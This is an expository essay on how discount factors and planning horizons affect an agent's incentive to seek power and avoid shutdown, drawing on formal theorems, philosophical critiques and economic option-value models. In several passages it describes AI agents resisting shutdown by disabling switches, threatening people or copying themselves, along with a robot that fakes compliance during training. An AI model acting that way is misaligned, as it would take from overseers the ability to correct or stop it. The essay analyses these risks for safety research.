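# Discount rates, planning horizons and the incentive to seek power

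## Discounting, planning horizons and power: the basic ideas

Discounting means giving a benefit or a cost less weight the later it arrives. Economists use it to compare the price of a dam today with the floods it will prevent over the next century, and Paul Samuelson put it into its standard mathematical form in 1937. Researchers who build artificial agents adopted the same formula. In reinforcement learning, which trains a program by scoring what it does, a designer chooses how much later scores count relative to present ones. This choice affects both how well the agent performs and how strong its incentive is to stay in operation, gather resources and keep its options open, which is behaviour central to worries about catastrophic risk from AI.

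Suppose an agent earns one unit of reward at every step for as long as it runs. Its operators plan to switch it off ten steps from now, but the agent can permanently disable the switch by giving up five units of reward now. It would then gain every reward from the tenth step onwards. An agent that weighs all times equally disables the switch immediately. An agent that considers only the current step never does, because the gain always comes later. For agents in between, the choice depends on how they discount future rewards.

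(An agent "cares" about a later reward, in the sense that matters for this subject, if a change in that reward could change what it does now. The word implies nothing about feelings.)

### Discount factors and effective horizons

The discount factor, written γ, is the weight of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. It lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps away gets weight γᵗ. Economists usually quote a discount rate r instead, which works like an interest rate per period of delay, so γ = 1/(1+r) and r = 1/γ − 1. Some machine-learning papers call γ itself the "discount rate", which can be confusing because a high γ means patience and a high rate in the economist's sense means impatience.

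Neither number is very informative without the length of a step. If a step is a day, a factor of 0.99 gives a reward one year away a weight of only about 0.026, even though 0.99 seems high. The British Treasury's rate for public projects, 3.5 percent a year, is equivalent to a daily factor of about 0.9999.

The weights on all future steps add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). This sum is the usual measure of an agent's effective horizon. It is also the present value of receiving one unit of reward per step forever, so the value of surviving the switch-off in the example is γ¹⁰/(1−γ).

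| γ | Equivalent rate per step | Effective horizon | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Value today of surviving the switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.1% | 10 steps | 0.00003 | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 1.01% | 100 steps | 0.37 | 90 |
| 0.999 | 0.10% | 1,000 steps | 0.90 | 990 |

At a price of five units, the agent with γ = 0.9 declines and the other two pay.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), still count. With γ = 0.99, more than a third of the total weight lies beyond step 100. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, therefore calls 1/(1−γ) the "quasi-horizon" and reserves "effective horizon" for the distance within which half the weight falls, about 69 steps at γ = 0.99. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the reader choose how much of the tail to ignore. Ignoring only the last one percent of the weight gives the same agent a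 horizon of 459 steps. A designer who wants an agent to disregard a distant event should probably use a figure like this last one, since a very large reward can still matter at a weight of one percent.

Modest changes in γ can determine whether a behaviour appears. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared an ordinary planning agent with one that puts extra value on gathering information. At γ = 0.9, the two behaved identically on a diagnosis task and a gambling task because the horizon was shorter than the number of observations needed to settle the question. At γ = 0.99, the information-gathering agent's success rate was higher than the ordinary agent's by 7 percentage points on diagnosis and 22 on gambling. On a third task, γ made almost no difference.

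More patience also doesn't always push a choice in the same direction. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork whose right branch pays 0, then 50, then −50, for a value of 50γ − 50γ². A very impatient agent ignores the 50, and for a very patient one the later loss nearly cancels it, so only agents with a middling γ turn right. A seizure of resources that brings quick gains and later punishment could likewise attract only moderately patient agents.

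### Other ways of weighing the future

Multiplying by the same γ at every step is called exponential (or geometric) discounting. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) compares it with several alternatives. The table below applies five forms of discounting to the switch-off example, assuming that the option to disable the switch remains available at every step until the operators act.

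| Shape | Weight on a reward s steps ahead | Is disabling the switch worth five units? |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 | γˢ | Not today; yes from six steps before the switch-off |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + ks) | Yes, and at any finite price |
| Fixed end date, at step 8 | 1 before the date, 0 from then on | Never |
| Moving window of 8 steps | 1 if s < 8, otherwise 0 | Not today; yes from two steps before the switch-off |
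| One-step myopia | 1 if s = 0, otherwise 0 | Never |

An agent that discounts exponentially behaves as though it had a fixed chance of dying at each step (one percent if γ = 0.99) and did not care what happened afterwards. It will still endorse its plans later, as will an agent that plans to a fixed end date. Agents that discount hyperbolically or plan over a moving window can make plans that they later abandon.

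Hyperbolic discounting is steep over short delays and gentle over long ones. The parameter k sets the steepness, and *Function-coherent gambles* (2025) gives the discount rate at delay t as k/(1+kt). With k = 0.5, the rate starts at 50 percent per step and drops to about 1 percent at a delay of 100. Over a delay of one step, this agent looks more impatient than an exponential agent with γ = 0.9, because it gives the reward a weight of 0.67 rather than 0.9. At 100 steps, it gives the reward more than 700 times as much weight as the exponential agent does. Its weights also add up to infinity, so it would pay any price for a permanent income. For this reason, Lattimore and Hutter propose a variant whose weights fall slightly faster. Measuring an agent's impatience over short delays could therefore be badly misleading about how much it stands to gain from surviving.

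The fixed end date and the moving window both cover eight steps on the first day, but the window then moves forward with the agent. An event outside the window today later falls inside it, which gives the agent a reason to act. An agent with a fixed end date never gains that reason for events after the date. However, someone must choose the date in advance, and the agent is no use for tasks whose benefits come after it.

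An agent's planning horizon can also lengthen with age. Hutter describes a discount sequence, with weights proportional to 1/(k(k+1)) at step k, under which the effective horizon always equals the agent's age. Hutter finds this somewhat appealing, since people seldom plan for more years than they have already lived. It would complicate a safety case, because a test early in the agent's life would understate how far ahead it later plans.

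### Why many goals favour survival and resources

Reinforcement learning describes the agent's situation as a series of states. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The aim is to maximise the return, R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁ is the next reward. An episode is the period over which training adds up reward, such as one game or one attempt at a programming task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes tasks that last a fixed number of steps, tasks that end on reaching a final state, and tasks that go on indefinitely. For endless tasks, designers either discount future rewards or maximise the long-run average reward.

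Not discounting at all can also cause problems when the horizon is infinite. Hutter gives the example of an agent that may press a button once, for a reward of (k−1)/k if it presses at step k. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, so an agent that does not discount waits for ever and gets nothing.

This set-up does not refer to survival or power, but the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have argued that both matter. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. The standard illustration, from Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a chess-playing robot. A robot that is off plays no chess, so by its own standard any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly.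 Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, so the robot has a reason to want more of them too. *The shutdown problem* lists ways a purely digital agent might resist being shut down, including disabling off-switches, making threats or promises, and copying itself to new servers.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation assumes that the agent has a goal that "extends some way into the future", since being around later would then help the agent achieve it. The argument gives an agent with no stake in later steps no reason to preserve itself.

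Other limits on a goal may not remove the incentive to acquire resources. Bostrom points out that an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet could still use resources from elsewhere to build defences or compute better plans for that planet. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count. A deadline prevents the use of resources from outside the goal's limits more cleanly than a spatial boundary does, because resources can be brought across a boundary, but nothing obtained after a deadline can help before it.

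Discounting restrains an agent less than a deadline does. Bostrom grants that a very high discount rate could discourage an agent from investing in technology. But he argues in a footnote that an agent that discounts future resources exponentially would never stop expanding, even if its territory grows more slowly than exponentially. The resources gained from a probe launched a hundred million years from now are worth almost nothing today, but so are the resources needed to launch it. The decision depends on the delay between spending resources and getting the return. For the same reason, the agent with γ = 0.9 in the switch-off example declines to make the sacrifice today but finds it worthwhile four steps later.

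Philosophers still dispute how much the convergence thesis predicts. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reports that J. Dmitri Gallow accepts that some aims are convergent but doubts that power is one of them, and that David Thorstad finds the existing formal arguments much weaker than their advocates suppose. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but predicts little in the many situations where an agent's options can't be ranked by power without knowing something about its final goals. It predicts more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), is the best-known formal treatment. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and treats the discount factor γ as a variable. When γ = 0, the best policy takes the highest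 reward available in the next state.

### Three things called "horizon"

So far "horizon" has meant how far ahead the agent cares. Machine-learning writers also use the word for how far ahead training assigns credit, and for the length of the tasks a system can complete. A system can have a long horizon in one sense and a short one in another.

Credit assignment is a feature of the training process. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether models might fake good behaviour to gain power, uses it to define an episode. An episode ends at the point after which a model could ignore every consequence of its actions without training actively penalising it. This may differ from what people would ordinarily call an episode. For example, a game of chess doesn't qualify if training also credits a move for its effects on later games.

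Even if training assigns credit only within each episode, the finished system may care about what happens afterwards, because reward changes a model's behaviour without dictating the goal behind it. *Scheming AIs* gives the example, from earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, of a hypothetical robot that is rewarded in training for going to location A but wants to be at B in the long run. If it heads for B during training, training will alter its goal, so it goes to A until training stops and then goes to B. Its training record looks just like that of a robot that wants to be at A. Training a system on short episodes is therefore not by itself evidence that it is myopic, though how likely ordinary training is to produce a system like this robot is a separate, empirical question.

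The length of task that an AI system can complete is a measure of its ability. The best-known version of this measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR timed skilled people on software tasks and then found, for each AI system, the task length in human working time at which the system succeeds half the time (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). For GPT-4 this was about four minutes. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's latest update. The figure for the leading models is now about a working week and doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

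People often misread task horizons. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that a task horizon is not the time an agent can work unattended. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor does not represent equal progress either. Nguyen and Fithian re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A long run can also reflect failure. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that repeated errors can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty. It also describes a 22-minute run of 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the system. One renamed an account and the other sent a message to the wrong person.

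None of this measures how much a system cares about the future. A system might finish a week of work by choosing each step for its immediate reward, while one that can manage only a few minutes of work might have goals that reach decades ahead but little ability to act on them. Game-playing programs are an old example of long tasks done with short lookahead. Hutter notes that many search a fixed number of moves ahead and add a heuristic score for the final position to make up for what the search cannot reach. In chess, this score commonly counts pieces, so the program gathers material even when its search doesn't extend to the checkmate that the material would help bring about. If a designer shortens an agent's horizon and then rewards intermediate gains to keep the agent useful, those rewards may bring back the incentive to gather resources.

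## Theorems on patience, shutdown and keeping options open

Suppose the operators in the switch-off example above will act at the next step instead of ten steps from now, and that the agent would earn one unit of reward at every step from then on if it kept running. If it shut down, it would lose future reward with a discounted value of γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which adds up to γ/(1−γ). It will therefore give up at most that much reward now to stay on. The limit is 0 units at γ = 0, 1 unit at γ = 0.5, 9 units at γ = 0.9 and 99 units at γ = 0.99.

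This result depends on the agent's goal, though, because this agent earns reward just by running. An agent rewarded only for finishing one job would give up much less reward to avoid shutdown. One that loses a little reward at every step would give up some reward to switch itself off. Researchers have therefore looked for theorems that cover agents whose goals nobody knows in advance.

### Measuring power across many goals

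Turner and colleagues turn the ability to achieve a wide range of goals into a number. Take a state s and a reward function R, which gives every state a reward. Let V\*(s, γ) be the highest discounted return that any policy could get starting from s. Then average over many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1 and makes it something like a reward per step. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

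The worked example gives each state an independent random reward, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. In a terminal state the agent collects the same reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2 at every γ. In another state the agent can either stay or move to a neighbouring state and stay there. It takes the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3 at every γ. The remaining state also has a neighbour, but the agent can't stay there and has to come back after each visit. It is guaranteed the better of the two rewards only every other step, so its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). This falls from about 0.67 for a very impatient agent, which values a brief visit about as much as a permanent move, to 0.61 at γ = 0.5 and 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

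These three states keep the same ranking at every γ, but it is easy to construct states whose ranking changes. For example, an agent might hold a budget that expires tomorrow or be enrolled in a training course. The budget lets the agent choose among three next states, all of which lead to the same final state. The course allows only one next state, after which the agent can settle in any of three final states. A single random reward averages 1/2 and the best of three averages 3/4, so the budget has a POWER of 3/4 − γ/4 and the course has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4. The course has more POWER when γ is above 0.5, because the agent then gives more weight to where it settles than to its next state, and the budget has more when γ is below 0.5.

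An agent with γ = 0 has no reason to pursue either kind. Turner and colleagues point out that when the rewards of the next states are drawn independently from the same distribution, each action is equally likely to be the best for such an agent.

### Counting goals by reshuffling rewards

The average depends on which reward functions it includes. If being off is the only thing that earns reward, the off state has the highest POWER. To address this, Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reshuffling its rewards among the states.

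In a simple example, an agent chooses between two doors. The left door leads to a room where the agent can settle, and the right door leads to a choice of two such rooms, equally far away. If a reward function makes the left door the better choice, swapping the reward of the left room with that of one of the right rooms makes the right door better. Each reward function that favours the left door therefore has its own counterpart that favours the right, so the left door cannot be the better choice under a majority of reward functions. The extra room usually means that the right door is better under a majority of them.

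Turner and colleagues prove a version of this for every discount factor γ. Their result requires the options available after one action to include a copy of the options available after the other, matched step for step. If the larger set also contains an extra option that is worth having, the majority is strict for any γ between 0 and 1. In their example of a robot in a room with a vase, breaking the vase only removes options, so optimal policies tend not to break it immediately, even when γ is fairly low. But Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries that this result needs as "hard-to-satisfy".

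An agent can usually switch off at once, while the alternatives take time to reach, so an impatient agent may prefer shutdown. Suppose an agent can either switch off or walk down a corridor and then settle in one of two rooms. The rewards 0, 0.9, 1 and 1 can be assigned to the off state, the corridor and the two rooms in 12 distinct ways. At γ = 0.5, seven of these favour switching off and five favour going on. For an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1, six favour going on, two favour switching off and four are ties. The impatient agent often switches off because it would have to go through the corridor before reaching a room.

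The best-known result about shutdown concerns this average-reward case. At γ = 1 the corridor stops mattering, and only the resting states, where the agent could settle, count. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of resting states contains a copy of another set, most reshuffled reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. These agents therefore tend not to end up in any particular resting state when several others are available. The off state is a single resting state that gives access to no others, so most reward functions favour avoiding it. In their Pac-Man example, the player dies by going left but can reach thousands of different resting states by going elsewhere. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble the game's own score.

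This result covers where an agent ends up, not how it gets there. For most goals, gaining power can even be a detour. Turner and colleagues show that an action that strictly increases POWER at γ = 1 still does so for γ slightly below 1, but they leave it to later work to show that the action also tends to be optimal. They only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. The theorems also assume an optimal agent in a finite world that it can fully observe. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the argument to a wide range of non-optimal decision procedures and reports results on transferring incentives from one discount rate to another.

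A majority can be large or tiny, and the corridor example shows how γ affects its size. Suppose the corridor leads to n rooms and every state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1. The average per-step value of going on is then (1−γ)/2 from the corridor plus γ × n/(n+1) from the best room. Because the reward for being off is also uniform between 0 and 1, this sum is the probability that going on beats switching off.

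| γ | 2 rooms | 9 rooms | 99 rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 70% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 86% | 94% |
| 1 (average reward) | 67% | 90% | 99% |

The number of options almost entirely determines which choice a patient agent prefers, but an agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.1 finds ninety-nine rooms hardly more attractive than two.

### Goals that fit an agent's training

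Training shapes an agent's goals, so a count over all possible goals may be a poor guide to real systems. Krakovna and Kramar's *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) counts only the goals that fit an agent's training, meaning those under which its behaviour in training was the best available. Several goals can fit the same training. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so wanting the coin and wanting to reach the end fit equally well. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

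Krakovna and Kramar then place the agent in a new situation, from which it can't return to any state it visited in training, and let it choose whether to shut down. Training didn't constrain the rewards of these new states, so swapping the rewards of two of them produces another goal that fits the training just as well.

1. Take a goal that makes shutdown the best choice, and pick some other state that the agent could reach and keep returning to. Add up its future visits to that state, discounting each one for its delay.
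2. If the total is more than 1, the reward for being off must be higher than the reward for the other state. Otherwise the agent would do better by staying on and making the visits.
3. Swap the two rewards. By staying on, the agent can now collect the higher reward more than once. By shutting down, it gets the lower one once. It stays on.

If n states pass the test in step 2, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that favour staying on. At least n/(n+1) of the goals that fit the training therefore lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90 percent.

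The discount factor γ determines how many states pass. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, γ has to be above about 0.82. For a state a hundred steps away, it has to be above about 0.97. As γ approaches 1, every state passes if the agent can reach it and keep revisiting it.

Some of the modelling choices favour staying on. In this model the agent receives the reward for being off only once, while in Turner and colleagues' model it keeps receiving it for ever. Krakovna and Kramar also allow no negative rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover an agent that is penalised for running. They would like to see this assumption relaxed, along with the high discount factor and the assumption that training picks at random from the goals that fit.

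### Paying to influence a shutdown button

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from the preferences of an agent that has already finished training, rather than from a count of goals. He asks whether such an agent could be useful and still leave its shutdown button alone, neither preventing people from pressing it nor causing them to press it.

According to Thornley's First Theorem, an agent will try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what happens after one. Among other conditions, the agent must plan at least one step ahead and must not mind tampering with the button as such.

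The Second Theorem shows that an agent can seldom avoid having such a preference. Take an agent whose job is to discover facts. It might find from 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long run, which makes 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Suppose it values three facts in a short run exactly as much as two in a long run. It prefers three facts in a long run to two in a long run, so it must also prefer three in a long run to three in a short one. Each short run can tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs. The proof assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Thornley is exploring whether training could produce agents that violate this assumption, and later researchers have tried to train agents to be neutral about how long they run.

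Patience comes in with the Third Theorem. Write ⟨6, 2, off⟩ for a history in which the agent gets 6 units of what it wants at the first step and 2 at the second, and then shuts down because someone has pressed the button. A patient agent, in Thornley's sense, will sometimes give up an amount e now for a gain of k × e later. It will also sometimes turn down an extra e now because it would lose l × e later. The theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences that depend only on the amounts at each step and the time of shutdown, and not on what other options are available. Leaving out the steps before, between and after the two that matter, the proof runs like this:

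1. Compare carrying on, ⟨i, j⟩, with shutting down after the first step, ⟨i, off⟩. Because its preferences are complete, the agent either prefers one of these or values them equally.
2. Suppose it likes carrying on at least as much. Being patient, it prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, j⟩. By transitivity it also prefers ⟨i − e, j + ke⟩ to ⟨i, off⟩. It will give up e now to prevent the shutdown.
3. Suppose it likes shutting down at least as much. Being patient, it prefers ⟨i, j⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. By transitivity it also prefers ⟨i, off⟩ to ⟨i + e, j − le⟩. It will give up e now to bring the shutdown about.

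So the agent is willing to accept a loss in every case. The more patient it is, the smaller k and l can be, and the more it will give up now for a later gain of a given size. If it discounts exponentially and the gain comes one step later, it will accept any loss up to γ times the gain.

Thornley argues that to meet even a low standard of usefulness, the fact-finding agent should prefer discovering 101 facts at the second step, ⟨0, 101, off⟩, to discovering 50 at the first, ⟨50, 0, off⟩. With exponential discounting, any γ above 50/101, or about 0.495, gives it this preference. The agent also values ⟨50, 0, off⟩ and ⟨50, off⟩ equally, because a step in which it finds nothing adds no value, so it prefers ⟨0, 101, off⟩ to ⟨50, off⟩. It will therefore use all the resources that could have gone into discovering 50 facts to delay shutdown by one step.

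Patience also makes an agent useful. Thornley expects that an agent with no patience at all would seem to be "flailing wildly", because a step lasts only until the agent's next action. Reducing an agent's patience therefore reduces how much it will give up to interfere with the button, but also how much it can do for its users. Thornley still thinks training impatient agents is a promising approach, if designers can make sure that interfering always requires the agent to give up more than it is willing to.

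Thornley assumes that patience and usefulness are linked. The premise is plausible, but he doesn't prove it, and the chess programs described earlier are a partial exception because they play well with limited lookahead.

Designers could also try to train agents to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts that they could be confident of the result. An agent that has learned not to block access to the button might still build a decoy or argue misleadingly against pressing it. Its aversion might also be too weak to outweigh an unusually attractive opportunity. Both problems are worse with a patient agent, because it will put more resources into finding a way around.

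### Objections about goals and training

Very little of the published criticism concerns the discount factor. The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written several papers about these theorems, mainly criticizes the goals they give to agents and the way agents come to have those goals. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also objects that a tendency to avoid shutdown, or even to seek some power, is much weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity.

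One older theorem does deal with taking resources. Thorstad describes a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which an agent adds up its utility over all regions of the universe and a fixed number of steps, without discounting. The agent takes resources from any region it doesn't care about if it can use them better elsewhere, and from regions it does care about if the gain is large enough. Thorstad replies that designers could make the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, and resources would then flow towards them. This dispute is about the agent's goals. A longer horizon would increase the agent's gain from moving resources, but it wouldn't determine where they go.

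J. Dmitri Gallow's objection is similar. As Thorstad reports it, Gallow finds that if we assume little about an agent's designers, only a few aims are convergent: keeping options open, keeping one's current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance. Disempowering people might not keep the agent's options open, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow therefore accepts something close to what Turner and colleagues prove about options, but questions whether seeking power over people follows from it.

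Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, attacks the counting argument. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, then by Turner and colleagues' own reasoning most reward functions favour entering it. Either the threat has an easy fix, or a sensible agent would see that all these states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict what it would do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. A decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady crossing the road, even though there are many ways to harm her and only one or two ways to help her.

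This seems a sound objection to treating the counts as forecasts. Turner and colleagues partly concede it, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. But the objection doesn't affect the calculation at the start of this section. If an agent does gain by running, γ still determines how much it will give up to keep running, however it acquired its goal.

Thorstad could have said more about the discount factor. The paper presents the preference for avoiding shutdown as holding at any discount rate and, for simplicity, omits the average-reward result that Turner and colleagues rely on. In the corridor example, an agent with γ = 0.5 favoured shutdown under most arrangements of the rewards, so the counting argument is weaker for impatient agents than the paper suggests.

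In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) discusses the other two sets of theorems. Thorstad objects that Krakovna and Kramar treat all goals that fit the training as equally likely. Real systems learn general features of situations and apply them to new ones, so a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. CoinRun shows that systems can generalise wrongly, but Thorstad notes elsewhere that many such examples involve very simple systems. The n/(n+1) figure therefore depends on a claim about training that current evidence doesn't support. Thorstad doesn't dispute the part of the proof that involves γ.

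The reply to Thornley is that a request to shut down changes the situation. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when its owner says so. Similarly, an agent that cares about what people want could learn from an urgent request that carrying on would be disastrous, and it could also value compliance as an end in itself. It would then no longer have the indifference to tampering with the button that Thornley's First Theorem requires.

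The Third Theorem doesn't use that condition. It still applies if the agent values compliance at each step, and it allows for an agent that will give something up to have itself shut down. Suppose the agent believes that ignoring a shutdown request would do lasting harm. The more weight it gives to the future, the more it will give up now to make sure the shutdown happens. Patience increases how much an agent will give up either to prevent or to cause a shutdown, and its goals and beliefs determine which it tries to do. Thornley counts causing a shutdown as a failure too, while Thorstad sees nothing wrong with it if the agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

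### Tarsney's defence without discounting

Tarsney objects to how the theorems handle time. They assume that an agent maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards, or that its training did so. This is a fairly specific kind of goal, so a theorem that depends on it gives only limited support to a claim about nearly all goals.

Tarsney instead uses a decision tree, which branches at each choice and chance event until it reaches a final outcome. The agent cares only about the outcome. One position in the tree gives the agent more power than another if it lets the agent bring about every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some further ones. Tarsney proves that an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the larger set of distributions extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses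 the more powerful position with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival often gives an agent more power in this sense, because an agent that survives can usually still do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened without it.

Gallow remarks that if power simply means being able to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, it is trivially worth having. Tarsney grants that these first results are elementary, but replies that they cover more specific aims, such as survival and gathering information, and show that an agent may make sacrifices to gain power.

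Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, which is why Tarsney can't always rank an agent's options by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome it chooses and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option because it guarantees a good result, while the second gives only an 11 in 12 chance of one. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second option because it gives a 1 in 4 chance of that outcome instead of 1 in 9, so no measure of power can predict both agents' choices.

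Tarsney's agents care only about the final outcome, not how long it takes to arrive, so in this respect they resemble agents with γ = 1. The defence shows that an incentive to seek power doesn't depend on adding up discounted rewards, but it provides no way to calculate how far impatience would weaken that incentive. Tarsney also leaves open how often an agent would seek power when it is unlikely to succeed and failure would leave it much worse off.

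## Economic models of option value and irreversible loss

POWER measures how well an agent's options would serve a wide range of goals, but an agent deciding whether to give up an option needs to know what that option is worth to it now. Economists worked out how to calculate this value in the 1970s while studying whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, both found that if building is irreversible and its merits will become clearer with time, leaving the land alone is worth more than a comparison of average benefits suggests.

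### Waiting to learn

Suppose a landowner can develop a site now or leave it for one period. Developing it earns 1 now and 1 next period, and permanently destroys the site. Leaving it earns nothing now, but next period the owner learns whether the untouched site is worth 4 or 0, with even odds, and can still develop it for a return of 1.

An owner who waits will keep the site if it is worth 4 and develop it if it is worth 0. This choice yields an average of 2.5 next period, or 2.5γ today, while developing now is worth 1 + γ, so waiting is better if γ is above 2/3. An owner who must commit now to keeping the site gets an average of 2 next period, or 2γ today, which is less than 1 + γ for any γ below 1.

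| γ | Develop now | Wait and learn | Commit now to keeping the site | Gain from being able to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.75 | 1.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 0.35 |

Arrow and Fisher's option value, also called quasi-option value, is the value of waiting to learn minus the value of committing now to keep the site. Here it is γ/2, so it shrinks as the owner becomes less patient, and below γ = 2/3 it is too small to affect the choice. Economists who study business investment usually measure the gain in the last column instead. That gain falls to zero at γ = 2/3.

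Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argues that the two measures are formally equivalent. But in this example, at γ = 0.9, the first is 0.45 and the second is 0.35, because an owner who couldn't wait would develop the site immediately. Fisher's proof works only if the owner would leave the site alone in the first period either way.

According to the OECD, this kind of option value requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more. How the learning happens also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. If the owner could discover the site's value only by building on it, waiting would teach the owner nothing. An agent that learns mainly by acting therefore has less reason to wait.

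The owner's attitude to uneven income matters too. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails for decision-makers who are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. Such an owner might refuse to give up all of today's income even for a good chance of earning 4 tomorrow.

### When to commit

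Firms face a similar problem when they build factories. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. At a discount rate of 10 percent, building now yields an average profit of $300 in present value. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises yields $386. The firm should wait, even though the factory already looks profitable.

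Patience led the landowner to wait, but it makes the firm likelier to build. At a rate of 5 percent, building now is worth $1,300 and waiting only $1,238. The factory would pay for itself even at the low price, so learning the price could not change the firm's decision. With these numbers, the firm builds immediately at any rate below about 7.6 percent, waits for news of the price between 7.6 and 23 percent, and never builds above 23 percent. Patience favours both building the factory and preserving the land because most of the benefit of each comes later.

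*Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment* (Chetty, 2004) shows both effects in one model. A drug company can study a product further before building a plant to make it. It builds immediately only if its expected profit is positive and would grow by less than the interest rate if it waited to learn more. In this model a bad product loses money at every interest rate, so even a very patient company wants to avoid it. When rates are low, raising them makes delay more costly and brings investment forward. When rates are high, raising them further leaves fewer products worth making. Investment is therefore greatest at an intermediate rate.

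Most uncertainty doesn't end after a year. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, let the value of a project rise and fall at random for as long as the investor waits. Let V be the present value of the project's benefits and I its cost. The investor should commit when V reaches

V\* = I × β/(β − 1)

where β is the solution greater than 1 of ½σ²β(β − 1) + αβ = ρ. Here ρ is the discount rate, α is the average growth rate of V, and σ measures how much V fluctuates. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed this approach in their 1994 book on investment under uncertainty. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no growth and fluctuations of 20 percent a year, β is 2, so the investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

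| Case | Benefits needed, as a multiple of cost | Value of the option per dollar of cost, if benefits only equal costs today |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 4%, no growth, fluctuations 20% | 2.00 | $0.25 |
| Fluctuations rise to 30% | 2.76 | $0.36 |
| Discount rate rises to 8%, still no growth | 1.64 | $0.18 |
| Discount rate and growth both rise by four points | 2.78 | $0.36 |

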